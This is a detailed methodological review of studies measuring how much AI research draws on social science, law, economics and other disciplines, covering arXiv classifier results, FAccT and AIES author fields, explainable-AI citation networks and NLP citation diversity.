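The classifier was right about 94% of the test sentences, of which there were only about 200. Half of the labelled sentences came from a keyword search, so societal sentences were probably much more common in the test than in ordinary papers, and that makes the accuracy misleading. Suppose the classifier misjudged 6% of societal and 6% of non-societal sentences throughout the collection. If it flagged 7.8% of the sentences in a group of papers, the true share *q* would follow from

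0.94q + 0.06(1 − q) = 0.078

which gives about 2%. Three-quarters of the flagged sentences would be errors. The real error rate is probably lower, since a sentence about network layers is easy to recognise as technical, but Markus and colleagues do not report accuracy on the random sentences alone.

A single sentence about society may be only a passing remark, so the researchers added a second measure. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to extract each paper's main research question from its title and abstract, then ran the sentence classifier on that question. They checked 200 of the extracted questions for accuracy, but report no similar check of whether the classifier, which was trained on sentences from papers, classified these questions correctly.

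"Societal" is a far broader category than AI safety. It includes safety, human oversight and explainability, but also job automation, climate change, hate speech, autonomous vehicles and pandemics. Annotators were instructed to accept even a brief mention, such as the use of political tweets as data. The most frequent topics included gender and race, language and translation, and medical imaging. A paper on reading chest scans could therefore score higher than a mathematical paper on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. The four categories also leave out arXiv's machine learning category, where researchers post a good deal of technical alignment work. Markus and colleagues do not report separate results for AI safety, so their trend may not hold for that field.

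### Mixed teams and computer scientists compared

Social science teams had the highest average share of societal sentences, at 20.9%, compared with 7.8% for computer-science-only teams. They also had the largest share of papers with a societal research question, at 35% compared with 8%. The last two columns below show how many percentage points higher each type of team was than computer-science-only teams, after a regression adjusted for other differences between papers.

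| Team type | Average share of societal sentences | Gap after controls, 90% threshold | Gap after controls, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | 7.8% | – | – |
| Natural science | 13.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Social science | 20.9% | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Three-way | 12.5% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

At the 90% threshold, controlling for year, arXiv category, team size and length reduces the gap between social science and computer-science-only teams from 13.1 points to 5.6. Much of the original gap probably arises because social scientists post more often in Computers and Society, where nearly everyone writes about society. At the 75% threshold, the gap falls by more than half again, and three-way teams overtake social science teams. Markus and colleagues describe the differences between thresholds as minor. The direction of the result is the same in every check they made, but its size depends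 heavily on how they define a social scientist.

One of their totals does not fit the table. They report that 26% of all sentences were societal, although no type of team averages more than 20.9%. The two figures can differ because the first pools sentences while the others average over papers, so that long papers count for more in the first. If paper *i* has *nᵢ* sentences, of which a share *sᵢ* is societal, then

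pooled share = mean(s) + cov(n, s) / mean(n)

The 26% is probably a mistake or the result of some other calculation. Computer-science-only teams wrote about 75% of the papers, so the mean in the table must be between 9% and 11%, and the covariance would have to add at least 15 points. The covariance is positive when longer papers have a higher societal share. Even if a tenth of the papers consisted entirely of societal sentences and the others had none, the societal papers would need to be about three times as long as the rest to reach 26%. In the regression, however, the societal share is about 0.3 points lower for every additional thousand words.

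The corresponding total for research questions, 12%, does fit. This implies that computer-science-only teams wrote about half of all papers with a societal question over the whole period (0.75 × 8% = 6%, out of 12%). Mixed teams, which wrote a quarter of all papers in the sample, wrote the other half of these.

### Why a share can fall while likelihood stays high

Computer-science-only teams wrote 49.0% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from social science teams fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and their share of papers with a societal research question fell from 28.5% to 5.8%.

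These declines are compatible with the higher averages for social science teams, because a group's share of the output depends on its size as well as its habits. Here is an invented example:

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by mixed teams | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, societal | 7 (35%) | 12 (40%) |
| Papers by computer scientists | 80 | 970 |
| Of these, societal | 4 (5%) | 97 (10%) |
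| Mixed teams' share of societal papers | 64% | 11% |

Mixed teams write more papers in the later year, and a larger proportion of those papers are societal. They are still four times as likely as the computer scientists to write a societal paper. Their share of all societal papers falls sharply because the computer scientists have become a much larger group and have doubled the proportion of their papers that are societal.

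In general, for groups A and B,

(output of A) / (output of B) = (papers by A / papers by B) × (rate of A / rate of B)

For every 100 societal sentences from computer-science-only teams, social science teams produced 52 in 2014 (25.7/49.0) and 5 in 2024 (3.8/71.2). Either social science teams wrote a smaller share of the papers, or their rate of societal sentences moved closer to that of computer-science-only teams, or both. If their rate had stayed at its overall average of 2.7 times the computer-science-only rate, their share of all papers would have had to fall from about 15% to 1.5%. Markus and colleagues report that this share did decline. They plot each team type's share of papers by year but not its yearly rate of societal sentences, so the two causes are hard to separate for social science teams.

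Computer-science-only teams went from writing 49.0% of the societal sentences to writing 71.2%. Their share of papers barely changed, and Markus and colleagues found no clear trend in the overall level of societal content, so the societal share of these teams' own text must have risen by roughly 45%. This supports the claim that computer scientists now write more about society.

It also means that the gap between mixed and computer-science-only teams has narrowed. If computer-science-only teams wrote 75% of the papers in both years, mixed teams as a whole went from having about 3.1 times as much societal content per paper as those teams to about 1.2 times as much. The second figure would be 1.6 if computer-science-only teams wrote 80% of the 2024 papers, and slightly below 1 if they wrote 70%. The earlier table averages all eleven years, so it may overstate how different mixed teams are now.

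### Has this research become less interdisciplinary?

The share of societal sentences from interdisciplinary teams fell from 51.0% in 2014 to 28.8% in 2024. Computer-science-only teams wrote about three-quarters of the papers, so they would produce about three-quarters of the societal sentences if discipline made no difference. Their share was well below that in 2014 but close to it in 2024, at 71.2%.

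AI research as a whole shows no such decline. The share of papers by computer-science-only teams changed by −0.013 points a year, with a *p*-value of 0.975. But with eleven yearly values, that slope and *p*-value imply a margin of error of about 0.9 points a year, so the share could still have risen or fallen by nine points over the decade. (Markus and colleagues write at one point that interdisciplinary teams make up about 75% of the total, but their chart shows that they must mean computer-science-only teams.)

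The decline is also limited to social science teams. Their share of the societal sentences fell 21.9 points between 2014 and 2024, while the share written by computer-science-only teams rose 22.2 points. Natural science and three-way teams together wrote 25.3% in 2014 and 25.0% in 2024, calculated by subtracting the published shares from 100%. A title about interdisciplinary research in general obscures the fact that the combined share of these other mixed teams was stable.

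Fewer social scientists may have left than the 3.8% figure suggests, because three-way teams include them too. Larger teams would move papers from one type to the other without anyone leaving. Suppose one researcher in ten has a natural science or medical label. A sociologist with two randomly chosen co-authors has an 81% chance (0.9²) of being in a team without such a person. With five co-authors, the chance is 59%. If the team does include such a person, the paper no longer counts as the work of a social science team. Markus and colleagues could settle the matter by reporting the share of societal papers with at least one social scientist or humanist among the authors.

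Team growth could also hide a fall in the share of authors from outside computer science, even if the share of teams made up only of computer scientists stays the same. If 75% of three-person teams consist only of computer scientists, and authors' discipline labels are independent of each other, about 9% of authors come from other fields. If the same is true of 75% of six-person teams, only about 5% do. Yearly counts of individual authors by discipline would show whether this happened.

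### What else could produce the trend

ArXiv changed over the decade. If computer vision and language research grew faster than Computers and Society, the category where social scientists are probably most common, that category's share of the collection would shrink even if nobody in it changed their habits. The regression comparing teams controls for category, but the trend lines do not. Calculating the trend separately within each category would remove this problem. Markus and colleagues also say they filtered the papers but don't describe how, so it is unclear whether the collection represents all years equally well.

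Social scientists may also have found other places to publish. Those who publish their AI work at the AIES conference or in law journals, and post nothing on arXiv, would drop out of the data. AIES is a growing venue for social questions outside the technical conferences, and its submissions rose from 162 in 2018 to 748 in 2025, according to the AIES (2025) programme. However, those figures are not broken down by discipline, and many conference papers also appear on arXiv.

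Even if Semantic Scholar's fields contained no errors, the labels would depend on how much a person has published. Suppose computer scientists each have an 8% chance of writing any given paper in a social science field. Those with one earlier paper would get the pure computer science label 92% of the time. Those with five would get it 66% of the time, because the 90% threshold allows no exceptions, and those with twenty would get it 79% of the time, because it allows two. An influx of newcomers with one or two earlier papers would therefore increase the number of pure computer scientists even if everyone had the same interests. Markus and colleagues do not explain how they labelled people with no earlier publications.

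People who study society with computational methods are the hardest to classify. A researcher trained in sociology who has spent years detecting hate speech may have published almost entirely computer science papers. If such careers have become more common, the data would show computer scientists replacing social scientists, even though the same kind of researcher is now classified differently.

Finally, much of the text is missing. The software failed to extract an abstract from 86% of the papers, an introduction from 18% and a conclusion from 35%. Only 35 papers lacked all three, but at least 21% must have lacked both an abstract and a conclusion, leaving only the introduction. Introductions tend to explain why a problem matters, so a paper's score can depend on which sections were extracted. Dividing by the length of the text does not correct for that. The gaps would bias the trend only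 if they changed over time or differed between teams, which is possible if, for example, social scientists more often end with a section headed "Discussion". The second measure also needs an abstract for each paper. Markus and colleagues could have taken these from arXiv's records, but they do not say whether they did.

Repeating the study with other papers would help with several of these doubts. *Who addresses A.I.'s ethical and societal concerns?*, a conference abstract by Gilardi, Stetsenko and Markus, describes a related analysis that adds papers from leading AI conferences and examines company researchers and citations, but it contains no results. Gilardi's publication list at the University of Zurich includes articles from 2026 but no journal version of the arXiv study.

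### Absorbed or displaced

Markus and colleagues offer three explanations for the shift. The first is that institutions have changed computer scientists' behaviour. Conferences such as NeurIPS began to ask for statements on a paper's social impact, workshops on fairness and misinformation multiplied, and the Ethics and Society Review made some funding depend on ethical reflection. They acknowledge that earlier studies found many of the impact statements perfunctory or one-sidedly positive. The classifier would also have missed most of these statements because they usually have their own section, so any effect would have to come through the rest of the paper. One could test this explanation by checking whether the trend steepened after the conferences introduced their requirements.

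Another explanation is that AI research has moved from basic methods to applications. A general-purpose language model lets a computer scientist work on medical questions or misinformation without first building a specialised system. The increase in societal sentences would then reflect a change in what the technology can do, and researchers' values need not have changed. The last explanation is the growth of computational social science, whose practitioners may be labelled as computer scientists. In that case, more individual researchers are combining disciplines in their own work, which a measure of team composition does not capture.

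These numbers may be a hopeful sign that computer science has absorbed social concerns, and that its researchers now consider discrimination and privacy without prompting from sociologists, or a worrying sign that other disciplines have been pushed aside, along with their methods and criticisms. Markus and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, but they mention a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in which AI researchers wanted the technology to have "human values" while paying little attention to the social sciences.

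When one discipline absorbs another's methods, it can lose what made them useful, according to Mussgnug (2026) in *Interdisciplinary research*. His main example is educational AI. Social scientists have long distinguished between a concept such as learning and the test score used to measure it, and have methods for checking how well the two correspond. Critics urged developers of educational AI to adopt these methods. Many did, but they often kept only the parts that reduce to a statistical test and left out questions about context, theory and what education is for. A tool can pass the statistical test and still be used to watch students or override teachers.

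Mussgnug relies on argument and examples and does not count how often this happens, but he identifies a difference that the sentence classifier cannot detect. A paper that runs a routine fairness test may contain the same proportion of societal sentences as a paper that questions whether the test measures fairness. To tell absorption from displacement, someone would have to compare the methods and arguments in societal papers by computer-science-only teams with those in papers by social science teams.

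Mussgnug also raises the possibility, without advocating it, of researchers treating AI applications as tools within existing disciplines. A system for predicting poverty or depression would then have to meet the standards of social science or psychology from the start. Researchers who accepted this might publish in the journals of those disciplines instead of posting on arXiv, and their closer integration would then appear in the arXiv data as a decline.

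## Disciplines at the AI ethics conferences and in research on explainable AI

Disciplines should be most likely to exchange ideas within AI research at the AI ethics conferences and in work on explainable AI. The conference organisers try to bring disciplines together. For example, the call for papers for the 2026 FAccT conference invites work from computer science, engineering, the humanities, law and the social sciences. Nobody planned research on explainable AI in that way, but computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers all have reasons to study how to explain a system's decisions to people.

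### Four years of FAccT papers

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined the 224 papers and abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. They developed codes for topic, application, dataset and research design, and tested them on a fifth of the papers before coding the rest. They classed 61.3% of the papers as science or engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social sciences or arts, 11.3% as philosophy, 11.3% as professional and 9.9% as law. These labels describe the papers, not the training of the people who wrote them.

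A paper could receive several labels, and the percentages add up to 123.5%. If every paper received at least one label, at most 23.5% received two or more, and some of those may be philosophy papers that also count as humanities. At least three-quarters of the papers would then have a single label, although the conference as a whole covered several disciplines.

About a third of the papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, and 18.9% used quantitative empirical methods such as randomised experiments. Fairness was a topic in 69% of papers and accountability in 26%. Most accountability work concerned self-governance, such as through auditing tools and industry standards, and Laufer and colleagues found little on regulation or its enforcement. AI governance was therefore a small subject at the conference, even though its programme included lawyers.

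Laufer and colleagues' citation network contains FAccT papers, every paper they cite and every paper that cites them. The team searched it for communities using a version of modularity that accounts for the direction of citations. One of the largest communities combines social science, ethics and accountability, and another combines fairness with machine learning. Most of the others have technical subjects, such as explainability, bias in image recognition and recommender systems. The communities seem to divide along disciplinary lines, though the algorithm, like CSET's, is designed to find divisions. A diagram shows the volume of citations between communities only as the thickness of lines, so the depth of the division is hard to judge.

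The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 replied. Respondents gave FAccT an average score of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. They were less sure that reviewers' varied backgrounds had improved peer review. The average there was 3.11, with a margin of error of about 0.45, which is indistinguishable from neutral. One respondent complained of people who read a handful of papers outside their expertise and then think they can produce new scholarship. Several wanted separate pools of reviewers for each kind of expertise, but another objected that this would create silos.

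The response rate was 6.5%, so the scores may reflect the views of people who especially like or dislike the conference. But the questionnaire can capture what people learn from talks in other disciplines, which citations and author lists don't show.

### Ethics conferences beside computer science conferences

In *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, a poster presented at AIES in 2021, Acuna and Liang compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 from ten large computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. They looked up each author's publications over the previous ten years in the Microsoft Academic Graph database and assigned the author to the field most common among those publications. They then computed the Shannon entropy of the fields at each type of conference.

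| | Ethics conferences | Computer science conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Field entropy | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| Main field is computer science | 46% | 36% |
| Main field is artificial intelligence | 24% | 52% |
| Authors who also publish at the other type | 25% | 0.92% |

The ethics conferences have the higher entropy, and Acuna and Liang report that the difference is statistically significant. They print a standard error of 0.5 for the ethics figure, but this is probably a misprint for 0.05, because a standard error of 0.5 would make the gap of 0.5 insignificant. However, the database counts computer science and artificial intelligence as different fields, so a conference attended only by computer scientists would score above zero if some specialised in AI.

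Merging the two fields changes the result in an unexpected direction. If they have shares *a* and *b*, merging them lowers the entropy by

(a + b) ln(a + b) − a ln a − b ln b

With natural logarithms, this lowers the figure for the ethics conferences by about 0.45, to roughly 1.43, and the figure for the others by about 0.60, to roughly 0.78. The gap widens from 0.50 to 0.65, which supports Acuna and Liang's conclusion more strongly than their own figures do. However, 70% of the authors at the ethics conferences still come from computing, while economics, psychology and sociology account for about 1% each.

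Neither law nor philosophy is among the ten most common fields of these authors, although Laufer and colleagues classed about a tenth of FAccT papers as law and slightly more as philosophy. The database may have assigned lawyers and philosophers to other fields, or people who usually publish in computing may have written many of the legal and philosophical papers. Looking up who wrote the papers coded as law would settle this and show whether a paper's approach is a reliable guide to its authors' discipline.

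In the last row, 25% and 0.92% refer to the same people, those who publish at both types of conference. The second percentage is much smaller because the computer science conferences have many times more authors, so the difference does not mean that ethics researchers are more willing to cross over.

Acuna and Liang also conclude that computer science conferences increasingly cite the ethics conferences, while the ethics conferences rely less and less on computer science. The increase is borderline significant (*p* = 0.051) and hard to interpret, because both ethics conferences began in 2018 and the number of their papers available to cite grew each year. Citations per available paper would have been a fairer measure. The data give no real evidence that the ethics conferences' reliance on computer science declined (*p* = 0.543).

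Human-computer interaction, an older field that also draws on several disciplines, shows how the ethics conferences might become their own main audience as they mature. In *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, Chen (2023) found that papers published at the field's three core conferences between 2010 and 2020 drew a growing share of their citations from those conferences. Recent papers received the least outside attention. This may partly reflect a delay, since researchers in the same field usually notice a paper first, but Chen also found that outside citations had become less common in recent years.

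### Newer counts

Both studies end before generative AI became the conferences' main subject, and more recent studies classify papers differently and do not repeat the count by discipline. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, which annotated four years of FAccT and AIES papers, traces the field to Western philosophy, to mathematics and statistics, and to critical studies of data and algorithms. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) covers 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and measures how Western, rich and educated the populations they studied were.

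The closest recent figures come from the programme chairs of FAccT (2026), who report a record 985 submissions, of which they accepted 325. By primary focus area, 115 of the accepted papers concern evaluations, 78 experiences and interactions, 40 power and practice, and 32 system development. Normative foundations and law and policy have 30 papers each (9.2%).

That is close to the 9.9% for law and 11.3% for philosophy in 2018–2021, so there is no sign that either subject's share has grown. The absolute change is large, however. FAccT accepted 30 papers on law and policy in 2026 alone, compared with about 22 law papers in its first four years combined. But focus areas exist to match papers with reviewers, and a computer scientist can choose "law and policy" too. Their usefulness also changes. The chairs of FAccT (2025) complained that over half of submissions had used the evaluations tag,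 which made it "somewhat uninformative".

FAccT also lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, to accommodate fields that expect publication elsewhere. Authors chose to publish only an abstract for 11 of the 218 papers accepted in 2025. Studies that use the proceedings as their corpus, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did, may therefore miss a few papers from the disciplines that are rarest there.

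### Who works with whom on explainable AI

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers on explainable AI up to the end of 2022. Most came from a search for papers with at least two relevant keywords, such as "interpretability" and "saliency", in the title or abstract. Jacovi then added papers from curated lists and from the references and citations of papers already found. Semantic Scholar supplied each paper's field, and each author was assigned the field of most of their papers. A paper counts as a collaboration between fields if two of its authors have different fields.

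The share of such papers has grown, except for an outlier in 2016. So many of the collaborations involve computer science that Jacovi drew a second graph without it to make the other pairs visible. The graphs show each pair's share of all collaborations without adjusting for how often fields would be paired by chance, so computer science would dominate anyway because it is by far the largest field. Larger teams could also explain some of the growth, as in the arXiv data.

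In research on explainable AI, computer science papers cite psychology and mathematics papers more often than those papers cite them. Computer science and engineering cite each other about equally, and papers in the remaining fields, including medicine, overwhelmingly cite computer science. The age of the papers affects these comparisons more than the size of computer science, which alone does not tilt them because a large field has both more papers that cite and more papers to cite. Medical work on explainable AI grew quickly after 2016, so much of it had little time to attract citations before Jacovi collected the data.

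Some papers classified as psychology are actually computer science. The ten psychology papers that computer scientists cite most include "A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" and "When Explanations Lie", both about techniques for neural networks. Jacovi warns that the data are noisy. Misclassifications like these make contact between fields look greater than it is.

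### Broad reading or one standard reference

Jacovi also asks which papers computer scientists cite when they go outside their field. The shares below are summed from the published lists.

| Field cited by computer scientists | Share of the most-cited title | Share of the ten most-cited titles |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44% | 80% |
| Philosophy | 6% | 32% |
| Psychology | 1% | 7% |
| Computer science | 1% | 7% |

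"Accountable Algorithms" alone receives 44% of the citations to law. To compare whole distributions, Jacovi computes the Shannon entropy of one field's citations to another, using each cited paper's share instead of each discipline's. With natural logarithms, the exponential of this entropy can be read as an effective number of papers. For example, if computer scientists cite ten law papers ten times each, the effective number is 10. If one of the ten papers gets 91 citations and the others get one each, it is about 1.6, because almost everyone uses the same standard reference.

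The law percentages fit a total of 54 citations: 24 to "Accountable Algorithms", four each to two other titles, two each to four more, and one each to another 14. By that reconstruction, the effective number of titles is 9.7 out of 21. Without "Accountable Algorithms", it would be 17 out of 20. Hardly any computer scientists went beyond this standard reference, but those who did cited a fairly varied set of titles. The collection contains more than 5,000 papers, so the low total is at least as informative as the concentration on one title.

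Low totals also limit entropy. A field with 54 citations cannot have an effective number above 54, whereas a field with thousands can have a far higher one. Drawing the same number of citations at random from each field would make the comparison fair. A rough version of this test supports Jacovi's finding. "Contrastive Explanation", the philosophy title that computer scientists cite most, would receive three or four of 54 random citations to philosophy, compared with 24 for "Accountable Algorithms".

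The field labels are a more serious problem for the law result. Semantic Scholar classifies "The Right to Explanation, Explained" as economics, and a well-known article on European regulation and the "right to explanation" as mathematics. One of the ten "law" titles is the name of a journal, *The University of Chicago Law Review*. Moving one popular article into law could change the 44% considerably, because there are so few citations in total.

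The ten most-cited philosophy titles receive 32% of the citations to philosophy, which is a mild concentration. Two of them, *Causality: Models, Reasoning and Inference* and *The Book of Why*, account for 9.1 of those 32 percentage points. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, wrote the first and co-wrote the second, so some of the citations counted as going from computer science to philosophy are to a computer scientist's work.

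Specialists also have standard references, so concentrated citations alone do not prove shallow reading. Psychology papers on explainable AI give about 10% of their citations within psychology to the ten titles they cite most, slightly more than the 7% for computer scientists. Three titles appear on both lists, including the misfiled paper on neural networks. Unlike entropy, this comparison shows whether newcomers read what specialists read, but it does not show how papers use the works they cite.

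A standard reference can also carry ideas from many other works. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) checked 17 papers on the subject from a workshop's reading list. Four cited relevant research on how people explain things, and one more had built its method on such research. Miller also wrote a long survey of that research for computer scientists, "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences". By 2022 it was among the ten computer science titles that computer scientists in Jacovi's collection cited most. In Jacovi's data, each of those citations counts as a citation within computer science, even when the citing author used the survey for an idea from psychology.

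Social science may still have stayed apart from the technical work, even though both are called explainable AI. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) groups the references in about 3,500 journal articles on explainable AI. The largest group combines surveys and conceptual papers with the social science of explanation, while the best-known explanation methods form groups of their own. *Position* (2026) reports that 77% of explainability papers at the main machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024 proposed new methods, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

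### Does a shared topic or venue produce exchange?

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, come closest to testing whether similar work leads to contact. They enlarged Jacovi's collection to 20,604 papers with 306,668 citations and divided it into research areas by who cites whom. For areas *i* and *j* with *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* papers and *Cᵢⱼ* citations from one to the other, the density of contact is

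pᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ / (nᵢ nⱼ)

Cunningham and Greene identify statistics, psychology and computer science as the foundations of the field, because long-lived areas in these subjects connected many other areas between 2000 and 2010. They found that papers on current topics cite these foundations only to a limited extent. Computer vision papers, for instance, draw more on work that became central more recently. But researchers in most fast-moving fields tend to cite recent papers, so this pattern may have little to do with disciplines.

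They then used a regression, with text similarity as one predictor, to predict the density of contact between each pair of areas, and looked for gaps, meaning pairs with much less contact than predicted. Most of the gaps they highlight are between a method and a possible application, such as counterfactual explanations (which describe what would have changed a decision) and object recognition. Computer scientists work on both sides of many of these gaps. One gap that does suggest a disciplinary boundary is between research on medical image analysis and an area on scientific understanding and mental models.

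The regression may hide other boundaries of this kind. Its second predictor is how similar the two areas' citation links to the rest of the network are. If psychologists and computer scientists study the same problem but cite separate literatures, those links will differ, so the model will predict little contact and the lack of contact will not count as a gap. Predicting contact from text similarity and publication dates alone, then comparing pairs of areas within a discipline with pairs across disciplines, would show the effect of the boundary.

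Venues raise another difficulty, because people who submit to a mixed conference may already be interested in other disciplines. The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law goes further than FAccT by requiring every paper to combine disciplines. Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025), in *SoK*, call this the "intersection rule": a paper must address a problem of interest to both fields, engage with both literatures and combine them. They give the example of Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, who turned the European data protection law's idea of "singling out" a person into a mathematical definition. Combining the fields changed a conclusion in this case, because Cohen and Nissim showed that a common way of anonymising data need not prevent singling out, although an official advisory body had said that it did. Because the rule selects such papers, high scores at the symposium would not show that attending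 it makes anyone more interdisciplinary.

FAccT's 2026 review process offers a better comparison. The chairs requested revised versions of 304 papers, then accepted 216 and rejected 88. Reviewers had judged all 304 promising but unfinished, and all had authors who wanted to attend. If the conference itself produces exchange between disciplines, accepted authors should later cite and write with people from other disciplines more often than rejected authors do, relative to each group's record before 2026. The comparison would be imperfect because the accepted papers were presumably somewhat better and some rejected authors will have attended anyway. The organisers hold the list of rejected papers, and the first useful citation data would take a year or two to accumulate.

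## Citations between AI research and economics, law and policy

The share of alignment papers' references that go to economics is hard to judge without knowing how often other AI papers cite economics. Several studies provide a baseline by measuring how often AI papers in general cite other disciplines. A limited search found no study that counts citations between technical alignment and economics, law or AI governance, so the closest evidence comes from related literatures and individual papers.

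### References in natural language processing

Wahle and colleagues provide the longest record, with a dataset of 76,745 papers from 1965 to 2022. The papers come from the ACL Anthology, an archive of conference papers on natural language processing. They made 3.1 million citations and received 1.8 million. Semantic Scholar's classifier, which is right about 86% of the time, sorted the papers they cited and the papers that cited them into 23 fields. A paper in two fields counted once for each.

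| Field cited | Share of citations from natural language processing |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% |
| Linguistics | 7.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.8% |
| Psychology | 2.6% |
| Sociology | 1.0% |
| The other 18 fields together | 4.2% |

The last row is 100% minus the published shares. It includes economics, law, political science and philosophy, as well as medicine and physics. Sociology ranks fourth among the fields outside computer science, so economics and law probably receive no more than 1% each. By this comparison, alignment papers with 1% of their references in economics would be fairly typical of AI research.

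Natural language processing papers used to cite other disciplines much more. The share of their citations going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. According to the abstract, the field's diversity index (one minus the sum of squared shares) fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Over roughly the same period, the average index for all 23 fields rose by 0.08, so the decline was not part of a general trend.

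The index values in the paper conflict with one another. Wahle and colleagues give 0.57 for all outgoing citations combined, but if 81.8% go to computer science, the index is highest when the other 22 fields share the rest equally:

1 − 0.818² − 22 × (0.182/22)² = 0.33

The main text also associates the index's fall to 0.31 with incoming citations and reports a smaller decline of 0.18 for outgoing citations. The percentages are a safer guide than the index because they leave little doubt about the direction of the change. Computer science's 83% share in 2020 implies an index of at most about 0.31.

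Papers in computer science as a whole give about 40% of their citations to computer science, half the share that natural language processing papers give. This estimate comes from subtracting figures reported by Wahle and colleagues. They found that the share of citations going to computer science exceeds the average for all fields by 73.9 percentage points in natural language processing and by 32.6 points in computer science.

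The evidence that natural language processing increasingly cites itself is more ambiguous. The share of its citations that went to other papers in the field rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, which Wahle and colleagues interpret as growing insularity. But the field grew over those decades, so there was far more of its own work to cite, and by 2022 its self-citation rate had only reached the average for the 23 fields. Those fields are broad disciplines such as medicine and psychology, however, so an equal rate in a much narrower field means that its citations are more concentrated.

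### Why another measure hardly changed

Li and colleagues examined 106,622 papers from 13 AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that field diversity changed little over that period. They computed the Shannon entropy of the fields each paper cited and of the fields that cited it. The averages ranged from about 1.4 to 2.0, depending on the subfield and direction of citation. Their natural language processing papers come from three conferences that the ACL Anthology also covers, so their data partly overlap with those of studies that use the Anthology.

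Much of the difference probably comes from the categories. Li and colleagues used the subfields of OpenAlex, an open citation database, which separate artificial intelligence, computer vision, information systems and computer networks. Suppose one paper cites ten works on artificial intelligence, five on computer vision and five on information systems, while another cites ten on artificial intelligence, five in economics and five in law. If economics and law each count as one subfield, both papers have an entropy of 1.04 (with natural logarithms). Under the 23 broad fields, the first paper's diversity index is zero and the second's is 0.625. A literature could therefore cite more kinds of computing in place of law and economics without changing Li and colleagues' measure.

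Another reason is that they calculated entropy for each paper, while Wahle and colleagues pooled all citations. If papers that cite mainly linguistics become rarer, the pooled index can fall while the average for individual papers stays the same. The studies also cover different periods, which matters because some of the shift towards computer science happened before 2000. Computing both measures on the same papers with the same categories would show how much each difference matters.

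The labels also look unreliable. Li and colleagues name computational mechanics, which normally means the simulation of solids and fluids, as a major source for research on web search. Misclassification seems a more likely explanation than theirs, which is that search algorithms depend on the field's computational theories.

The entropy results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that reliance on outside disciplines is growing, and the paper's other citation measure covers only the five AI subfields. On that measure, general AI conferences went from citing their own papers at 2.0 times the expected rate to 0.4 times. Citing a computer vision paper instead of a general AI paper contributes to that decline, even though both are AI papers. In computer vision, the same ratio rose from 4.1 to 6.2.

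### Industry money and social scientists

A claim that AI research is becoming insular may be about who funds it and have little to do with disciplines. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, co-authored with Wahle, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They sorted the papers by the funding listed in their acknowledgements: 4,801 had industry funding, 25,190 had only other funding, and 19,820 had none. The share of citations that industry-funded papers gave to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups.

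That average includes the industry-funded papers themselves. If *x* is their share and *y* is the mean share for the other two groups, then

x − (x + 2y)/3 = 2 points, so x − y = 3 points

The gap is small, and the other two groups favoured their own kind of paper more strongly, so the title's claim of "greater insularity" for industry-funded work is misleading on this measure. Acknowledgements are also an imperfect guide to industry's role, because a paper by a company's own staff may name no funder and count as unfunded.

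In the same study, 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers went to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. Eight of the ten fields are in computer science. Industry-funded research thus cites a slightly narrower range of fields, but computer science dominates the citations in all three groups.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft Academic Graph to trace citations from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art strongly, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Frank's summary of the results, *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, reports that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research written in industry. Frank worries that the social effects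 of this research may go unnoticed until companies deploy it.

Co-author Iyad Rahwan's summary, *evolution of AI*, adds that the social and behavioural sciences are not keeping up with the volume of AI research. This can happen even when their interest in AI is growing. If the number of AI papers grows tenfold and sociologists cite three times as many of them, the share they cite falls by 70%.

### The nearest evidence on governance

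Existing maps provide little evidence on governance. Roytburg and Miller list governance terms under ethics, so their network cannot separate governance from ethics. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), which covers papers in the Web of Science database, finds that research on AI governance is still limited compared with AI research as a whole. Its central keywords are "education", "ethics" and "ChatGPT", which describe the papers' subjects but give little indication of whether lawyers, political scientists or computer scientists wrote them.

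The closest thing to a direct measure comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, for which Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped these by bibliographic coupling, which links two documents if they cite the same works. When *k* documents in the collection cite a work, it adds 1/*k* to the strength of the link between any two of them. If 200 documents cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it adds only 0.005 to the link between two of them, whereas a treaty commentary cited only by those two would add 0.5.

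After screening, Jehn and colleagues had ten clusters, including one on AI and one on governance. All ten shared some references, though sometimes very few. The largest overlaps were between a cluster of founding texts and the clusters on AI and climate change. The researchers think that many authors elsewhere cite the founding texts for their definitions of catastrophic or existential risk. A governance scholar and an AI researcher can therefore share references because both define the same term, even if neither uses the other's work.

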